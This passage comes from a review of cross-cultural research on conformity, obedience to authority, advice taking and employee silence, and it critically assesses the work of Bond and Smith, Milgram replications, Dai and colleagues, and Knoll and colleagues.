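Bond and Smith's models fit the data poorly. After they had accounted for individualism and eight features of the experiments, the results still differed from one another nearly three times as much as chance alone would produce. Something else was affecting conformity, perhaps participants' suspicion that the others were actors, which few studies can rule out. The models fit much better among experiments that used Asch's later set of lines, which suggests that much of the unexplained variation came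 from differences in procedure. The cultural results in those experiments were similar to the results overall.

The data on cultural values came from Hofstede's survey of IBM employees and Trompenaars's survey of staff at other multinationals, while most participants in the experiments were students. Some experiments also took place decades before or after the surveys. Bond and Smith argued that such mismatches would make them underestimate the effect of culture. This is right if the errors are random, since random errors tend to make a relation look weaker. However, Bond and Smith didn't adjust for national wealth, so some of the difference they attributed to individualism may be due to schooling or living standards.

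They took the agreement between the three surveys as strong support for their hypothesis. The agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of IBM. But they compared all three surveys with the same set of experiments, so an unrepresentative result from Fiji or Ghana could bias every comparison in the same direction. People in collectivist countries probably conform somewhat more in this task, but the figure of 0.42 is very uncertain.

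### Japan, and whether "conformity" is the right word

Researchers have studied Japan more closely than any other country usually described as collectivist, and the results are mixed. Frager (1970) repeated Deutsch and Gerard's version of the task with Japanese students and found less conformity than in the United States. Some students seemed to go against the majority when the majority was right. Williams and Sogon (1984) found very high conformity when the majority were the participant's friends (d = 3.11), and much less when they were strangers. Matsuda (1985) compared three kinds of relationship between the participant and the majority, and didn't find the differences he had expected.

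Later Japanese experiments haven't settled the matter. Franzen and Mader describe one by Takano and Sogon, in which 40 male students gave the wrong answer on 25% of critical trials, the same as the average for close replications of Asch's experiment, most of them American. In another, Mori and Arai used glasses instead of confederates to make one member of each group see different lines from the rest, so that everyone was answering honestly. The women conformed about as much as Asch's participants and the men not at all, but there were only 16 women and 10 men.

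One explanation for these results is that collectivism means loyalty to particular groups. Someone whose loyalties are to family, friends and close colleagues may have little reason to go along with strangers, and may care less about their opinion than an American would. For this reason, some psychologists had predicted that collectivists would conform less than Americans in the usual Asch experiment. Bond and Smith found the opposite on average. They suggested that participants may have regarded the strangers as fellow students and therefore as members of their own group, but none of the experimenters had asked participants whether they saw the strangers this way.

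Comparing public with private answers could help explain why collectivists conform. If they have adopted the group's goals, privacy should make less difference to them. Bond and Smith raised this possibility but could not test it across countries. In their meta-analysis as a whole, conformity did not differ significantly depending on whether the majority would learn the participant's answer. However, only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and some later American experiments found more conformity in public than in private.

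Bond and Smith also questioned whether "conformity" is the right name for participants' behaviour. The word suggests weakness, which they thought reflected a Western belief that people ought to state their opinions when others disagree. Where people value harmony more, agreeing in public while privately disagreeing may count as good manners. They proposed that "tactfulness" or "social sensitivity" might describe the behaviour better, and that a person who insists on the correct line may seem tactless.

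This caution is sensible for a task in which nothing depends on the answer. A student who politely agrees that a short line is long hasn't harmed anyone, and may well speak up about a mistake that matters. But tact can have the same effect as fear if the listener doesn't recognize it. Where everyone understands that "looks right to me" can be a courtesy, a local manager may know to ask again privately, while a foreign manager may take the words at face value.

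### More recent work

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in 2021 with 202 students at the University of Bern, each in a room with five confederates. Participants gave wrong answers on 33% of critical trials, which is close to Asch's result and difficult to reconcile with a steady decline in conformity in Western countries. When the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also cited an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that found a rate of 35%. They concluded that group influence is universal, and these figures suggest that it is widespread. But the experiments used different lines and procedures, so the rates are weak evidence of which country's students conform most.

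The Swiss experiment also tested opinions. The confederates all answered yes or all answered no to questions such as whether trade unions should have more power. Among participants who heard yes, 72% also said yes, compared with 29% of those who heard no. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader considered very close to the 33% error rate for lines. But the error rate measures a rise from almost no errors, while the gap for opinions compares two groups that were influenced in opposite directions. If the influence was equally strong in both directions, it changed the share saying yes by about 19 points in each group.

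Bond and Smith had expected cultures to differ more in conformity on opinions than in conformity on judgments of lines, and opinions are closer to what subordinates and bosses discuss. Few researchers have compared countries on conformity of opinion. Capuano and Chekroun reviewed 48 articles on conformity published since 2004 and found little agreement about the effect of culture. In one British experiment, students from collectivist countries conformed more than those from individualist countries when face to face, but not when they communicated by computer. A study of people's preferences found no difference in conformity between participants in China, South Korea and the United States. Capuano and Chekroun pointed out that most researchers had recorded only where participants were born or lived, and had not examined hierarchy within groups or how severely a culture punishes people who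 break its norms.

Psychologists call the second of these cultural tightness. People in a tight culture enforce social norms strictly, while people in a loose one tolerate more deviation. Researchers measure tightness by asking people, for example, whether others in their country would strongly disapprove of someone who behaved inappropriately. Tightness differs from power distance because it concerns how strictly people enforce norms, whatever those norms are. A tight culture could strictly enforce a norm against contradicting a superior, or one requiring engineers to report every doubt about safety.

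Tightness may predict the influence of norms better than individualism does. *Synthesizing the Role of Culture in Social Norms Influence* (2025), a systematic review of 32 cross-cultural studies, found mixed results for individualism and collectivism but more consistent results for tightness, although few researchers had used it. Most of the studies (81%) explained their results with a theory of culture, but only 38% measured the cultural trait. The rest relied on assumptions about the countries, which is risky because people within a country differ so much.

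People in individualist countries may even conform more in their feelings. In *Adherence to Emotion Norms Is Greater in Individualist Cultures*, Vishkin, Kitayama and colleagues (2022) used data on more than 200,000 people in 69 nations to measure how much emotions varied within each country. Emotions varied less in individualist countries, which they interpreted as a sign of greater conformity. They explain this by arguing that people enforce norms about whatever their culture values most. Collectivists value harmony, which depends on behaviour, while individualists value self-expression, which makes it important to have the right feelings to express.

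*Which Cultural Dimensions Predict Variations in Emotional Conformity* (Smith, Kirchner-Häusler, Grigoryan and 34 other researchers, 2025) repeated the test with 6,168 students in 28 nations. Students rated how often they felt each of 15 emotions, such as pride, guilt and calm, and how often they would like to. Their answers to both questions were more alike in more individualist nations, but the difference was clear only for positive emotions in the first question and negative emotions in the second. Students in looser cultures also agreed more about which emotions they wanted to feel, so strict norms about behaviour don't seem to come with uniform feelings.

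These results make it harder to describe whole nations as conformist, but they are weaker evidence about whether people give in to others. Students filled in the questionnaire alone, with no majority to agree or disagree with, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that neither project measured conforming behaviour. People can also have similar feelings because they lead similar lives. Response style might matter too, since a country will appear more varied if some of its students habitually choose the ends of a scale. The researchers adjusted for how far average answers were from the midpoint, which should remove only part of this problem.

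*The Influence of Social Norms on Consumer Behavior* (2021), a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to messages about what others do or approve of, offers a rare comparison between the influence of groups and that of authority. Mentioning close group members made the messages more effective, but mentioning authority figures did not. The messages' effect on approved behaviour was similar across cultures, while their effect on disapproved behaviour was stronger in traditional ones. The result for authority figures may not apply to managers, who can withhold promotions, because an authority figure in an advertisement has little power over a shopper who ignores the message.

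## Experiments in which the other party is an authority

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter applies the pressure himself, unlike the experimenter in the Asch task. Researchers have run versions of Milgram's experiments in about ten countries. Few experimenters have studied how culture affects people's reactions to a superior's opinion, as opposed to orders.

### Milgram's experiment outside the United States

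Milgram's volunteers had to raise the voltage each time a "learner", played by an actor, gave a wrong answer. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Researchers usually report the percentage of volunteers who continue to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, collected the results of Milgram's standard versions and of similar experiments by others up to 1985. Eight came from outside the United States:

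| Country | Volunteers | Notable feature | Fully obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 16 | A student project with a 19-year-old experimenter | 87.5% |
| Italy | Not listed | Learner close to the volunteer | 85% |
| West Germany | Not listed | None listed | 85% |
| Austria | 56 | "Ultrasound waves" instead of shocks | 80% |
| Jordan | 96 | Children aged 6 to 16 | 73% |
| Jordan | 24 | None listed | 62.5% |
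| Spain | 24 | Rate estimated from a graph | 50% |
| Australia | 50 | Orders came from a supposed fellow volunteer | 28% |

Blass later compared the averages in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* (2011). About 61% of volunteers obeyed fully in the American experiments and 66% elsewhere, and he concluded that readiness to obey is one of the constants of human behaviour. The 66% average probably includes an Indian experiment, for which a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges gives a rate of 42%. Adding that rate to the eight in the table gives an average of 65.9%.

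Obedience rates don't follow power distance. Austria has the lowest score in Hofstede's original data, 11, and West Germany scores 35, yet at least 80% of volunteers obeyed in both. India scores 77 and had one of the lowest rates. This is weak evidence against a link, because rates in the United States alone ranged from 30% to 91%. With that much variation within one country, a single experiment in Austria or India reveals little about national differences. The samples were also small. With 24 volunteers, a rate of 62.5% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

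In the Australian experiment, a difference in procedure may look like a difference in culture. The volunteers took orders from an actor they believed was another volunteer, and who therefore had little rank. The low obedience rate may mean that Australians are unusually disobedient, or just that people anywhere are less willing to hurt someone on the orders of an equal. The decade matters less, since Blass found no relation between the year of an experiment and its obedience rate. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* describes a 2015 replication by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues that found even more obedience than Milgram did, but used weaker shocks.

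Even perfectly matched experiments would measure obedience to orders, not deference to opinions. The experimenter expresses one opinion, that the shocks may be painful but are not dangerous, and the psychologist Don Mixon argued that many volunteers believed this and expected no real harm. If Mixon was right, some of the obedience was sincere deference. But the obedience rate combines volunteers who trusted the experimenter with those who thought he was wrong and gave in anyway, so two countries with the same rate could have quite different proportions of each.

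It is also unclear what kind of authority the experimenter has. He is in charge of the session, and he presumably knows about shock machines. Milgram at first stressed the right to give orders, but in 1983 he accepted that expertise was present too. One of his volunteers, an electrical engineer, stopped at 255 volts and answered the experimenter's assurances by citing his own experience of shocks. Blass showed students a film of another volunteer and had them rank six explanations for his obedience. The experimenter's expertise came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by his right to give orders at 2.40 and fear of bad consequences at 2.71, although he had no power to punish anyone. The differences between these three were not statistically significant.

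### Having no say in a boss's decision

*Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) examined how people react when a boss makes decisions without asking anyone. Earlier research, most of it American, had found that people react badly to decisions in which they had no say. Brockner and colleagues suspected that people object mainly when being left out violates a norm, and so should mind less where they expect those in charge to decide alone. They called having a say "voice", meaning an opportunity that the boss gives or withholds, not an employee's choice to speak up.

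In the first experiment, 136 business students in New York and 118 trade students in three Chinese cities imagined working for a company going through big changes. Some read that their new manager repeatedly consulted the staff before making the final decision. Others read that the manager decided without consulting anyone and then announced the result. A third group were told nothing about the manager's style. All then rated their commitment to the company, for example whether they would trust it or start looking for another job. The second experiment compared 183 American students with 114 Mexican students and left out the third group.

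| Participants | Commitment if the manager decides alone | Commitment if the manager consults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

People in all three countries preferred to be consulted, but Americans cared more about it. In each experiment, commitment was about the same in both countries when the manager consulted people, but differed when the manager decided alone. This interaction, in which the effect of consultation depends on the country, explained 3% of the variation in commitment in the first experiment and 2% in the second. These percentages make the difference sound smaller than it is. Deciding alone lowered commitment by about 1.5 standard deviations in the United States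 and 0.6 in China, and by about 1.9 in the United States and 1.1 in Mexico.

Part of the difference came from how participants saw the manager. When they rated from 1 to 5 how much the manager tried to involve them, the manager who consulted nobody scored 1.60 among the Americans and 2.90 among the Chinese. The Chinese students had read the story in English, so some may have misunderstood it, but Mexicans who read it in Spanish also saw less difference between the two managers than Americans did. Those who saw less difference may have been comparing the managers with worse ones. They may also have avoided the ends of the scale, which would make them appear to react less to everything.

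In the third study, 244 students in Germany and 206 in Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute with another person. They rated how much say they had in resolving it and how satisfied they were with the outcome. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong, and the interaction explained 1% of the variation. This study has little to do with bosses, because the other person didn't have to be an authority and could have been, for example, a friend who owed the student money.

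Brockner and colleagues also measured each participant's power distance orientation, to test whether it explained the differences between countries. In the second and third studies, it explained them fairly well. Once they allowed the effect of having a say to vary with a person's orientation, the country no longer made a significant difference. In the first study, neither made a significant difference when both were in the model, perhaps because the questionnaire was unreliable. Its four questions had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.26 within each country, far below the usual standard.

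The fourth study surveyed 253 employees of one pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China, and their supervisors. Employees reported how much influence they had at work, and supervisors rated their performance. Among employees with a low power distance orientation, those with more influence were more committed (a correlation of 0.38), more satisfied (0.35), more inclined to stay (0.27) and better performers (0.21). Among those with a high orientation, none of these correlations exceeded 0.08. The interactions between influence and power distance orientation explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in these outcomes, and the one for performance was only marginally significant. The researchers didn't vary anyone's influence in this study, so some employees may have gained influence by performing well.

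None of the four studies recorded whether anyone agreed with the boss, and an employee can think a decision is foolish but stay loyal to the company because deciding is the boss's job. The results do support acceptance of rank as one of the proposed routes to deference, since people who accept hierarchy are less bothered when a superior ignores them. They also suggest that managers in China or Mexico lose less goodwill by never asking for opinions. Such managers may therefore hear fewer objections even if their staff are just as willing to object when asked.

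### Speaking up to a supervisor

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication*, came closer to measuring disagreement. They ran four studies with 1,063 participants in total, and proposed that people who accept hierarchy communicate badly with superiors because they fear them. This explanation is close to Hofstede's view and contrary to GLOBE's.

In the first study, 246 Chinese adults rated their own power distance orientation and how well they communicated with people at work. Those with a higher orientation reported worse communication with superiors (a correlation of −0.32). The correlations for colleagues (−0.12) and subordinates (−0.11) were weaker and not statistically significant. This suggests that the problem is specific to superiors, since people who were shy or poor at explaining things would have trouble with everyone.

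The second study surveyed 211 participants in three rounds, six weeks apart. They rated their power distance orientation first, then their fear of authority, with statements such as "I feel fear in front of people with higher ranks", and finally their communication with superiors. Orientation correlated with fear at 0.56 and with communication at −0.21, while fear correlated with communication at −0.34. These figures imply that holding fear constant would shrink the correlation between orientation and communication from −0.21 to about −0.03. Fear could therefore account for nearly all of that correlation.

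Some of this result comes from the wording of the questions. One of the five statements about communicating with superiors was "I feel anxiety when I communicate with my leaders", so people who fear authority would score worse even if they spoke up as often as anyone else. The other four were mostly about whether participants and their superiors understood each other, and none of the five was about whether the participant had ever contradicted a boss.

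The third study avoided this problem and was the only one of the four to use random assignment. Its 185 Chinese participants first unscrambled ten sentences. Half of them were given sentences that endorsed hierarchy, for example that obedience from subordinates to superiors is necessary for social order, and the other half were given sentences that endorsed equality. This technique, called priming, is meant to bring an idea to mind before the main task. Participants then imagined that they were engineers whose supervisor wanted to cut the cost of a building by changing its design. In the scenario, their own analysis was that the change would make the building less safe, but not enough to cause an accident. They rated how far they would argue for the original design and how far they would follow the supervisor without discussion.

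On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant more willingness to speak up, the hierarchy group averaged 5.17 and the equality group 5.71. The difference is moderate (d of about 0.45), and both averages are well above the midpoint, so even people who had just written ten sentences in praise of obedience mostly said they would speak up. The hierarchy group also reported more fear of authority, averaging 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.17 in the equality group. The researchers estimated that fear accounted for a little under half of the difference in willingness to speak up (0.23 of 0.54 points).

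Participants could easily have guessed what the researchers wanted, because they arranged sentences about obedience, then answered questions about hierarchy and fear of authority, before reading about the supervisor. No group arranged neutral sentences, so it is unclear whether the hierarchy sentences made people quieter or the equality sentences made them bolder. Dai and colleagues also had no version in which a colleague of equal rank proposed the cheaper design, so the hierarchy group might have been more accommodating toward anyone, not just a supervisor.

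In the fourth study, 210 Chinese and 211 American participants answered the questionnaires from the second study. The Chinese participants reported a higher power distance orientation (3.42 against 2.35) and more fear of authority (3.37 against 2.74). They averaged 2.12 for communication with superiors, compared with 3.85 for the Americans. This gap of 1.73 points is about 2.5 standard deviations, and fear of authority accounted for only about a tenth of it (0.17 points).

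The Chinese average of 2.12 is hard to believe, because Chinese participants in the first two studies averaged 3.71 and 3.79 on the same five statements, close to the American figure. Reversing the scale would turn 2.12 into 3.88, so a scoring error could explain the result, as could a very different group of participants. If the earlier averages are more typical, the two countries hardly differ in communication with superiors. The differences in orientation and fear don't depend on this scale, but the fourth study is poor evidence that Chinese employees communicate much worse with their bosses than Americans do.

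### Advice from someone of higher rank

The most direct way to test whether people in some cultures defer more to a superior's opinion is to measure how far they move toward it. Psychologists already have a standard method for this. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

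weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates a region's rainfall at 1,000 mm, sees an adviser's figure of 1,200 mm and settles on 1,100 mm has given the advice a weight of 0.5. To study deference across cultures, an experimenter would vary only the adviser's rank and repeat the experiment in several countries.

No published experiment appears to have compared how people from different cultures respond to an authority's opinion. Schultze and Chen (2025), reviewing the field in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, knew of only one published experiment that compared advice taking between cultures at all. In that experiment, by Mercier and colleagues, Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. But the questions included the year of Marilyn Monroe's death, and the Japanese students' first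 estimates were much less accurate. People rely more on advice when a task is hard, so the result may have had nothing to do with culture.

Schultze and Chen designed a fairer task, in which students in Germany and China estimated the rainfall of 12 unnamed regions from three or six imperfect measurements. The adviser was a computer simulation that also had three or six measurements, and participants knew how many it had. On average across the regions, the adviser's information was as good as theirs, so the best overall weight to give its advice was 0.5. Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and German students 0.37. Chinese students more often averaged the advice with their own estimate, while German students more often ignored it. German students also responded more to the quality of the advice, raising its weight by about 9 percentage points when the adviser had six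 measurements instead of three, compared with 5 points for Chinese students.

A simulated adviser has no rank, so the gap of 7 points can't be deference to a superior. Schultze and Chen thought it might reflect a collectivist preference for compromise, and they left power distance for later research. The gap shows why an experiment on rank would need an adviser of equal rank for comparison. Suppose German students gave a fellow student's estimate a weight of 0.37 and a professor's 0.45, and Chinese students gave them 0.44 and 0.60. The Chinese students would give the professor's estimate 15 points more weight than the German students did, but 7 of those points would apply to any adviser, so only the other 8 would be evidence of greater deference to rank.

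Experiments within one country do show that an adviser's position matters. *The Influence of Different Types of Power and Status on Advice-Taking* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments that distinguished an adviser's power (control over what others receive) from status (the respect others feel). Participants followed advice more when the adviser had either, but power made a clear difference only when the adviser also had high status. People followed high-ranking advisers because they thought them more competent, while the adviser's perceived warmth had no consistent effect.

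This supports the idea that people defer because they assume a senior person has earned the post. It fits poorly with the idea that they defer out of fear, since a frightened participant should yield to a powerful adviser whether or not anyone respects him. However, Duan and colleagues used imagined advisers who couldn't punish anyone, so participants had little reason to be afraid. Their results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues if perceived competence affects what people believe and fear affects what they dare to say. Neither group compared the effect of an adviser's rank across countries, so it is still unknown whether people in high power distance countries are quicker to assume that a boss is competent.

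*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* reports an experiment in the United States and Japan in which participants who had given a wrong answer learned that an expert disagreed with them. Some had seen for themselves that the expert was reliable, while others had only read an argument that he was. Compared with seeing it, reading the argument cut the odds of a change of mind by about 92% in Japan and 65% in the United States. The experiment varied competence and not rank, but these Japanese participants showed little inclination to trust expertise they had not seen for themselves.

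### Changing beliefs instead of comparing countries

Even with large samples, comparisons between countries have trouble isolating the effect of power distance. Chinese and American participants, for example, also differ in language, schooling, income and labour law. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to grow up in one country or the other, but they can randomly assign people within a country to be reminded of hierarchy or equality. If the groups then behave differently, their upbringing can't be the reason, because chance decided who was in which group.

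Some researchers combine the two approaches. *High Power Distance Enhances Employees' Preference for Likable Managers* uses a method called countercultural priming with participants in China, which scores 80 on Hofstede's index, and Denmark, which scores 18. In each country, one group receives no prime and presumably relies on the values it grew up with. The other group is primed with the opposite culture's values, so Danes think about hierarchy and Chinese participants think about equality. If primed Danes respond more like unprimed Chinese participants, power distance probably explains some of the difference between the countries. If the primes work but the difference stays the same, something else is the more likely cause.

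Priming people by having them arrange sentences for a few minutes is a weak substitute for a lifetime in a culture. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the two sets of sentences produced a difference of 0.38 points in power distance orientation, about a third of the gap between their Chinese and American participants. Priming also changes only what is on a person's mind, not the boss or the penalties for disagreement. If employees in some countries keep quiet because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs for speaking up, experiments that change beliefs will underestimate how much the country matters.

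## Workplace surveys of speaking up and staying silent

Surveys can draw on employees' experience of real bosses instead of imagined ones. Two of the largest surveys on silence cover 24 and 33 countries, but the researchers measured silence so differently that the same person could easily count as silent in one and outspoken in the other.

### Counting "No Opinion" answers

For *Breaking the silence culture*, Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt used a multinational company's 1997 staff survey. Management distributed the questionnaire and promised anonymity, and the response rate was 78%. The researchers excluded expatriates from the company's home country and analysed answers from 136,018 people in 421 local units across 24 countries.

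The researchers measured silence by how often each person chose "No Opinion" on the 21 questions that offered it, since the survey didn't ask about silence. Someone who chose it three times scored 0.14 (3 ÷ 21), which was about average. Five of the questions asked how useful the employee's last performance appraisal had been, and three asked how well local managers led, followed through on decisions and monitored the results. One was about a "customer day". The rest asked how the company compared with its competitors and which channels of communication deserved more emphasis.

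Huang and colleagues accounted for each country's wealth and individualism, and for employees' age, sex, length of service and type of job. They then added Hofstede's power distance index. Higher scores on the index predicted more "No Opinion" answers, with a coefficient of 0.15, but the index explained only about two additional percentage points of the variation. The coefficient was statistically significant, while the improvement in the model as a whole narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. The researchers described their hypothesis as marginally supported.

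The country averages show how loose the relation is:

| Country | Power distance index | Share of "No Opinion" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 65 | 21% |
| Mexico | 81 | 20% |
| Malaysia | 104 | 17% |
| United States | 40 | 15% |
| India | 77 | 14% |
| Britain | 35 | 12% |
| Austria | 11 | 10% |
| Portugal | 63 | 7% |
| Turkey | 66 | 7% |

Belgium, Portugal and Turkey have almost the same power distance, yet Belgian employees chose "No Opinion" three times as often as Portuguese and Turkish employees. Across all 24 countries, the correlation between power distance and the rate of "No Opinion" answers is about 0.32, which is too low to be statistically significant with so few countries. A straight line through the averages rises by 3.6 percentage points for every 60 points of power distance, or less than one extra "No Opinion" in 21 questions.

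Individualism had no significant relation to these answers (a coefficient of −0.04). This reverses the pattern in the line-judging experiments, where individualism predicted conformity and power distance did not. Management was asking the questions, so this is what one would expect if power distance matters mainly when the other party is a superior. But the effect of power distance is so small that it supports this idea only slightly.

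### When involvement schemes help

Conditions in the local unit mattered more than the country's power distance. Employees rated how far they had taken part in the company's quality programme, through activities such as quality meetings and team-building. They also rated how participative the climate was, for example whether they could communicate openly with those above them "without fear of reprisal". These two ratings explained another 16% of the variation in "No Opinion" answers.

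The researchers then estimated how strongly involvement went with silence under four conditions. A more negative number means that "No Opinion" answers fell more steeply as involvement rose:

| | Weak participative climate | Strong participative climate |
|---|---|---|
| Low power distance countries | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| High power distance countries | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

In high power distance countries, holding quality meetings made no clear difference unless employees also felt that managers wanted to hear from them. Huang and colleagues argued that formal involvement is unexpected in such countries, so employees need a consistent message before they take it seriously. Earlier research had suggested that such schemes might even backfire. Robert and colleagues, for example, found that practices meant to give employees more power were associated with lower job satisfaction in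 India.

An encouraging climate, by contrast, had much the same relation to silence in countries with high and low power distance. This fits better with the idea that employees in high power distance countries have something to say and are waiting to see whether it is welcome than with the idea that they think only bosses should have opinions. A friendlier boss shouldn't make much difference to employees who think that.

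The correlation doesn't show that managers can reduce silence by changing the climate. All the answers came from the same questionnaire, and employees with plenty of opinions may volunteer for quality meetings, which would produce the same correlation.

### Having no opinion

Employees who choose "No Opinion" may really have no opinion. A new recruit may not have had an appraisal yet, and a machine operator may never have seen a competitor's product. Fewer than half of the 21 questions concern a boss or management. Someone who is nervous about the boss seems to have little reason to avoid saying whether the company is good at developing new technology.

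Huang and colleagues acknowledged this problem but defended their measure. They pointed out that people who chose "No Opinion" on one topic tended to choose it on others (Cronbach's alpha = 0.67). Women and younger, newer and lower-ranking employees also chose it more often, and earlier research had found these groups to be more silent. But newer and lower-ranking employees probably also know less about the company, so ignorance would produce much of the same pattern. The correlations were also weak, and the strongest was −0.16, for job level.

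The measure can also miss deference. An employee who thinks the local managers are hopeless but rates them "very good" has expressed an opinion, so the researchers count that person as speaking up. If insincere praise is more common in high power distance countries, the study will underestimate the difference between countries.

The researchers noted that anonymity could have the same effect, since someone who speaks freely on an anonymous form may still say nothing in a meeting. However, the fear question in Hofstede's index made some relation with silence likely from the start. The study is therefore weak evidence that power distance makes employees withhold their views. Its finding about climate is more useful because it compares people's reactions to their own workplaces as well as national averages.

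### Four reasons for silence in 33 countries

Between 2014 and 2019, Knoll and colleagues asked 8,222 employees directly about their silence at work. The employees came from 35 samples, two each from Canada and Switzerland and one from each of 31 other countries. They rated how often they had kept quiet for each of 12 reasons, three for each of four motives, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). The reasons for resigned silence included "nothing would have changed, anyway", and those for fearful silence included "fear of negative consequences".

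| Sample | Resignation | Fear | Protecting others | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 4.60 | 3.69 | 4.56 | 2.59 |
| Canada (English) | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| Australia | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.06 |
| All participants | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.60 | 2.58 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.52 |
| Denmark | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 2.18 |
| China | 2.57 | 2.35 | 3.11 | 1.84 |

English-speaking Canadians reported more silence out of fear than any other sample, and Chinese employees reported the least. Chinese employees also reported the least silence out of resignation and self-interest. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the usual picture of outspoken Westerners and quiet East Asians. Only 5% to 8% of the variation was between samples, so differences between people in the same country were far larger.

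To test the role of culture, the researchers used GLOBE's scores for how societies are in practice, which were available for only 21 of the 35 samples. They tested power distance alone, and then together with assertiveness and in-group collectivism, which is pride in and loyalty to one's family or organization:

| Reason for silence | Power distance alone (95% interval) | With the other two dimensions (95% interval) |
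|---|---|---|
| Resignation | 0.38 (0.07 to 0.70) | 0.54 (0.04 to 1.03) |
| Protecting others | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.72) | 0.47 (−0.13 to 1.06) |
| Fear | 0.13 (−0.17 to 0.44) | 0.43 (−0.12 to 0.97) |
| Self-interest | 0.12 (−0.24 to 0.47) | 0.04 (−0.58 to 0.65) |

Countries with higher power distance had more resigned silence in both tests, and more silence to protect others when power distance was tested alone. The coefficients are in standard deviations of country averages, which differ little, so a coefficient of 0.38 for resigned silence means that a country with power distance one standard deviation higher averages roughly 0.16 points more on the seven-point scale.

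In-group collectivism predicted none of the four motives, although the researchers had expected it to predict three. There is no sign here that group loyalty keeps people quiet at work, even though it may make them agree with their peers about the length of a line.

Another form of collectivism, which GLOBE calls "institutional collectivism," is the extent to which organizations and public institutions encourage people to share resources and act together. Employees reported less resigned silence where it was higher (a coefficient of −0.48). Knoll and colleagues suggest that people in such societies may see an objection as help for the team rather than as dissent. They had not predicted this result, which came from testing nine cultural dimensions against four motives. About two of those 36 tests should be significant by chance alone, but the interval for this result (−0.74 to −0.22) is well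 away from zero, so it is less likely than most to be a fluke.

### Why Chinese employees might report so little silence

Differences between the samples could explain part of the contrast between China and Canada. The Chinese participants came from Shenzhen and were 33 years old on average, and 11% were managers. The English-speaking Canadians were about 40 on average, and 43% were managers. Neither sample was representative of its country.

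The questions may also mean different things to different people. People can report staying silent only if they noticed a problem and saw speaking up as an option. Knoll and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in how people define these situations and how well they remember them. A Canadian who believes that employees ought to speak up may remember every time she kept quiet, while a Chinese engineer who says nothing because he thinks the decision was his manager's to make may not regard this as silence.

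*Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* offers some support for this explanation. It surveyed Korean health workers using a Korean translation of a Swiss questionnaire about patient safety. Those who had worked on patient safety tasks noticed more concerns than their colleagues and spoke up more, but they also reported more resignation about speaking up. People who see more problems have more opportunities both to speak up and to stay silent, so a high silence score doesn't necessarily identify the quietest employees.

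Knoll and colleagues also found that people with the same underlying level of silence tended to answer the 12 statements somewhat differently in different countries. They compared averages using a method that allows for this, but small differences between countries remain uncertain. The relation with power distance depends on the same averages, so the doubts about China and Canada apply to it too.

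### Resignation or fear

Knoll and colleagues concluded that power distance is not associated with fearful silence. But in the Chinese studies by Dai and colleagues, fear of authority accounted for nearly all of the link between a person's power distance orientation and poor communication with superiors. If both are right, the role of fear depends on the setting.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. In the combined test, the coefficient was 0.54 for resigned silence and 0.43 for fearful silence. Only the coefficient for resigned silence was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the data can't show that power distance affects one more than the other. Samples with more resigned silence also had more fearful silence, with a correlation of 0.76, and about 20 country scores are too few to separate two motives that vary together so closely.

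Dai and colleagues asked whether people felt fear in front of those of higher rank, while Knoll and colleagues asked about fear of negative consequences and of appearing vulnerable. An engineer who blushes and loses her words whenever the director walks in would score high on Dai and colleagues' measure, but she might score low on Knoll and colleagues' if she knows that the director has never punished anyone for disagreeing. Dai and colleagues also counted anxiety as a sign of poor communication, so their measures of fear and communication were likely to be correlated.

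Their measures of power distance also differ. Dai and colleagues compared people in China by their own beliefs about hierarchy, while Knoll and colleagues compared countries using managers' descriptions of their societies. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the two earlier studies of individuals that Knoll and colleagues cite also found no substantial link between power distance and fearful silence.

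Finally, people may not know or admit why they kept quiet. "It wouldn't have changed anything" is a more comfortable explanation than "I was scared". The two motives can also be hard to separate, because even a slight risk is not worth taking for an objection that nobody will act on. The evidence across countries is stronger for resignation than for fear, but it doesn't show that employees in high power distance countries aren't afraid of their bosses.

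### Whom managers rely on for guidance

Researchers can also ask whose views people take into account, which is closer to deference than silence is. For *Cultural Values, Sources of Guidance, and their Relevance to Managerial Behavior*, Smith, Peterson and Schwartz (2002) surveyed middle managers in 47 countries, with a median of about 100 per country. For each of eight common events, such as appointing a new subordinate, replacing equipment or dealing with differences of opinion in the department, the managers rated how much eight sources of guidance affected what was done. The sources included their superior, their subordinates, colleagues at their own level, formal rules and their own experience.

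Smith and colleagues combined four of these ratings into an index of "vertical" guidance:

vertical guidance = formal rules + superior − own experience − subordinates

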